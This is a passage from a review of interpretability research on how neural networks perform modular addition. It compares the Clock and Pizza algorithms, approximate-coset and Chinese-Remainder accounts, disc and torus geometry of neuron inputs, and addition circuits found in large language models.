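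The original paper names both training settings and starting weights as causes of which algorithm a network learns, but people often shorten the findings to the claim that different training runs produce different algorithms. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reported that networks sometimes find the Pizza instead of the Clock, without mentioning the change to attention. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) likewise describes trained networks as split between the two. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) is closer to the original paper.

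Zhong and colleagues showed mainly that changing the architecture changes which algorithm a network learns. Each run in their main experiments had its own attention rate and starting weights, so we can't tell from them how much the seed matters by itself. The seed probably matters somewhat, since it took several attempts to get the Pizza at width 1,024.

Yip and colleagues held the architecture fixed while changing the seed. Their networks learned different frequencies, but most doubled the angle in the same way. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied how the starting weights affect which frequencies a network learns. They trained 50 networks from each of ten random starting embeddings and found that frequencies that were stronger at the start were more likely to survive (a correlation of 0.85). These networks differ in the circles they use,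 which is a smaller difference than using another algorithm.

The short version also leaves out most of the networks, because Zhong and colleagues related attention and width to the algorithm in a main comparison that excluded networks without circular embeddings. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the excluded embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which they left for later work to explain.

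Some of these networks may not use an unusual algorithm. A network counted as circular only if its embedding matched a single wave almost exactly along each of its first four principal components, the directions in which the embedding varies most. Ding and colleagues found that principal components only loosely match the circles in an embedding, so a network could contain circles and still fail the test.

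Zhong and colleagues compared Clock and Pizza networks after training. They kept only runs that reached 100% accuracy on unseen sums, and chose a small p and a large share of training examples to speed up learning. They did not measure how long networks took to generalise after fitting the training examples, so their results do not show whether the delay in grokking differs between the two algorithms.

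## Are the Clock and the Pizza really two algorithms?

Zhong and colleagues treated the Clock and the Pizza as different algorithms because they reach the answer by different steps. Two later papers by one group of researchers dispute this. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both are versions of one more general algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, goes further and concludes that the Clock does not arise in practice. The first claim has better evidence than the second.

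### One kind of neuron

McCracken and colleagues trained networks without attention, transformers with constant attention and transformers with ordinary attention, each with one to four layers. They then looked at what every neuron receives before the ReLU, for every pair of inputs. In the first layer, nearly all neurons fit the same formula:

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

As before, w = 2πk/p, and the shifts s and t set the values of a and b to which the neuron responds most strongly. Its output weights follow cos(w(c − s − t)), so it raises the score of s + t the most. On a clock face with k = 1, a neuron with s = 10 and t = 3 raises the score of 1 the most. Its input is largest, at 2, for 10 + 3, and is still 1.87 for 11 + 3. For 4 + 9, which also equals 1, its input is −2 and it outputs zero, so the network needs other neurons with different shifts.

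The Pizza neurons that Yip and colleagues described are the special case in which s and t are equal. The input to a pure Clock neuron would instead be a wave in a + b, which no sum of a function of a and a function of b can produce.

To test the formula, the researchers replaced each neuron's input with the best-fitting waves. The networks remained 100% accurate over a wide range of learning rates and weight decay settings, with ten seeds for each. In the later layers of transformers, the researchers had to add waves in a + b to get a good fit. Some first-layer neurons also carried a weaker second frequency, but this became rarer as they widened the layer from 512 neurons to about 16,000.

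The same analysis explains the odd embeddings that Zhong and colleagues left out of their main comparison. In one network with frequencies 8, 25, 35 and 42, plotting two principal components against each other gave a circle when both belonged to the same frequency and a looping curve when they belonged to different ones. The odd embeddings were therefore ordinary circles, plotted with components from different frequencies mixed together.

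### Approximate cosets

In addition mod 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers. A neuron with this frequency responds the same way to 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form a coset. Since 67 is prime, addition mod 67 has no cosets of this kind. There the wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers. Its values at 0, 6, 12 and 18 are 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961, so the neuron responds to these numbers similarly but not identically. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. It contains a starting number and the numbers reached from it by equal steps in both directions, using the step size that changes the wave least.

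They compare the whole network to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. To find 10 + 3 (mod 12), one can add the remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The remainders after division by 3 are 1 and 0, which add to 1, so the answer is 1, 4, 7 or 10. The remainders after division by 4 are 2 and 3, which add to 5, and 5 leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer is 1, 5 or 9. Only 1 is on both lists, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12).

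The Chinese Remainder Theorem doesn't help with a prime such as 59, which can't be split into smaller factors. A network can still do something similar with approximate cosets. Each frequency gives high scores to a set of candidate answers, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. When they trained 5,000 networks to add mod 66, where exact cosets exist, the networks tended to learn frequencies that match those cosets. But a network often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that match no exact coset.

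The definition of an approximate coset is very broad. The set can be any length, and at frequency 1 it is just a block of neighbouring numbers. The researchers' own proof shows that every neuron that computes a wave meets the definition. Saying that neurons fire on approximate cosets therefore adds little to the finding that they compute waves, and the real evidence comes from the experiments that replaced neurons with waves.

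### How many frequencies are enough?

McCracken and colleagues also estimated how many frequencies a network needs. They modelled the logits as the sum of m equally strong waves with randomly chosen frequencies, so the right answer scores m. The right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

If ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the second term in the numerator is zero, because ln 1 = 0, and the denominator is ln 31.4 − 1 = 2.45. For p = 59, the numerator is 2 × 4.08 = 8.16, so m must exceed 3.33 and 4 frequencies suffice. For p = 590, the numerator is 12.76, so m must exceed 5.21 and 6 frequencies suffice, only two more than for p = 59, although the addition table is a hundred times larger.

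The derivation approximates the cosines near their peaks, and McCracken and colleagues call the result a heuristic in their appendix. But it matches their experiments, in which the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p for values of p from 3 to 4,999. The exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which used every available frequency, as the theory of Morwani and colleagues predicts. Adding either an embedding or a second layer cut the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

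This calculation can't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because it starts from the logits. It would apply to any network that produces waves in a + b − c, however it computes them.

### Other groups

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group operation use cosets or approximate cosets. They based this on their own work on modular addition and on the coset circuits that Stander and colleagues found in networks trained on permutations. They did not test any groups in between.

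The same team has since studied the dihedral groups, the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. An early version, *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, reported coset and approximate coset circuits in networks without attention. The later paper, *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, which the machine-learning conference ICML accepted for 2026, also covers transformers. In both types of network, neurons fire on cosets or approximate cosets. Each cluster of neurons solves a smaller version of the problem, and the output weights add up the results. As in modular addition, the number of clusters a network needs grows only logarithmically.

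*Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result for groups that work like several separate clocks with the same prime number of hours. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, also lists July 2026 work on the even permutations, in which the clusters correspond to a more general kind of coset structure.

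These results support the conjecture, but they come from largely the same researchers, and cosets are not the only way to describe such networks. For example, He and colleagues describe them using irreducible group representations. The two descriptions overlap, so both could be correct. For modular addition, McCracken and colleagues showed that measuring a rotation matrix along a single direction gives a shifted wave. The embedding therefore need not store whole matrices, contrary to what Chughtai and colleagues had proposed, but what it does store still comes from a group representation.

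### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took all the neurons with the same frequency as one cluster and asked what shape their inputs form. Each pair (a, b) gives one point, whose coordinates are the inputs to the neurons in the cluster. They assumed that every neuron follows the formula above, and proved that there are then two possibilities:

- If s = t in every neuron, the inputs depend on only two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, doubled, and the points lie on a disc.
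- Otherwise, the inputs depend on four numbers: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b.

Adding a's coordinates to b's flattens the torus into the disc. The Clock would instead put every point on a single circle, at the angle w(a + b), however far apart a and b were.

The researchers then downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the Pizza and the Clock, and examined one cluster in each, at frequency 17 in the Pizza network and 21 in the Clock network. In both clusters, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance, which is consistent with either a circle or a disc. The points from the supposed Clock network formed a disc almost identical to the Pizza's, which counts against the Clock because its points should form a circle. When the inputs are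 renumbered so that the wave has frequency 1, the neurons in both clusters were also most active when a and b were close together. Zhong and colleagues had taken this kind of dependence on a − b as a sign of the Pizza.

For comparison, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks that place the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. These networks produced a torus, with four components that each explained about a quarter of the variance.

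They also trained hundreds of networks of their own and recorded which pair of inputs made each neuron most active. For both kinds of attention, these pairs clustered around a = b. In networks with up to three layers, they counted the holes in each cluster's shape, since a disc has none and a circle has one. The first layer mostly formed discs for both kinds of attention, and later layers formed discs or circles.

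### Does the Clock occur in practice?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice." The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026 also states that both kinds of attention implement the same algorithm.

The theorem can't establish this, because it assumes that each neuron's input is a sum of one wave in a and one in b, which already excludes the Clock's multiplication. The conclusion therefore depends on how well real neurons fit that assumption, and they don't fit it perfectly. According to the paper's appendix, some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention carry a wave in a + b as well as the two separate waves. The researchers describe attention in these networks as a weak non-linearity, too weak to make every neuron compute the product, but the networks are still doing some of the Clock's multiplication.

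Zhong and colleagues' measures also still separate the two kinds of network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared networks with constant and ordinary attention, using a standard distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance was 0.775 for gradient symmetry and 0.208 for distance irrelevance, so the distributions overlap but clearly differ. The released Clock network's low gradient symmetry (33%) also means that it must do more than add the two embeddings before its ReLU layer.

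The paper's treatment of these numbers is hard to follow. The main text groups both kinds of attention with networks that simply add the two embeddings, because all three form discs. But in the appendix, both kinds are so far from those networks on the two measures that the researchers conclude neither performs vector addition.

The preprint also has smaller inconsistencies. It gives 703 as the total number of networks in one place and as the number of each type in another. It also gives two values, 0.0237 and 0.0338, for the distance between the two kinds of attention networks in where their neurons are most active. Both values are small compared with their distances from the side-by-side networks, 0.17 and 0.20, so that discrepancy probably doesn't affect the argument.

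Differences in training may matter more. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the possible sums, while Zhong and colleagues used 80%. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also used a learning rate three times as high and weight decay 25 times as strong for ordinary attention as for constant attention, so their two groups differed in more than attention. The released networks avoid the difference in training data because Zhong and colleagues trained them, but there are only two.

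*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, an abstract by much the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues), is more cautious. It reported both patterns in both architectures, with Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and the logits. Any accurate network has to produce a wave in a + b somewhere, since the answer depends on a + b, but networks can differ in how much of it comes from the attention and how much from the ReLU layer. The best reading of the evidence is that networks with ordinary attention mostly add, as the Pizza does, and multiply to varying degrees. This also fits the gradual change that Zhong and colleagues saw as they increased the attention rate.

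### What counts as the same algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues compare their general algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of linked points by visiting all of a point's neighbours before moving further out. Programmers can store the list of points in different ways, which may produce quite different machine code, but they still call it breadth-first search. By this standard, the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm, because both place the inputs on circles, use several frequencies and choose the answer that scores well on all of them.

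Zhong and colleagues would have little reason to object, since their own description of the two algorithms includes all of this. They claimed that the algorithms differ in the steps in between, mainly in whether the network multiplies or averages before the ReLU layer. McCracken and colleagues accept this distinction and describe the Clock and the Pizza as very different circuits that can carry out the same plan; only the later paper denies that the circuits differ.

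The intermediate steps matter for predicting what a network will do. For example, an ideal Pizza with one circle can't add two inputs that lie opposite each other on the circle, while an ideal Clock can. Knowing only the plan that the two algorithms share would not be enough to predict which sums would fail after a network was damaged.

A description can also be so abstract that every accurate network fits it. McCracken and colleagues discuss this using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry it out. They place their general algorithm at the first level, where all accurate networks trivially agree, but it is more specific than that. A network that had memorised the whole addition table would be accurate too, but it wouldn't need waves, clusters of neurons with a shared frequency, or a number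 of frequencies that grows with the logarithm of p. The general algorithm rules out some ways of adding, but it doesn't determine whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza.

### Addition in large language models

The same ambiguity affects research on large language models, which mostly do ordinary rather than modular addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that GPT-J represents numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. Its middle layers turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. The paper also found helices for a + b in two other models and took this as compelling evidence that all three use the Clock. But a network could also reach a + b by the Pizza's route, so the helix alone doesn't show how the model combined the inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht,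 Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found something closer to the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts this to February. It reuses a set of 28 neurons across tasks, and these split into clusters that each handle a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the AI company Goodfire reported that changing these circles changes the model's answer, but it only tested changes many times larger than the values that normally occur, and it called its account incomplete.

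Language models have much more similar frequencies than the small networks do. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that models from different families share the same dominant ones. But in *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 even in a simple count of how often each number appears in the training text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. A simple classifier recovered a number's last digit well from the transformer's embedding but no better than chance from the LSTM's, even though the LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10. Shared frequencies are therefore weak evidence of a shared algorithm. Not all researchers describe arithmetic in terms of circles. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) attributes it to a small core of neurons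 that apply simple rules of thumb, and finds that the same core handles symbols, code and word problems.
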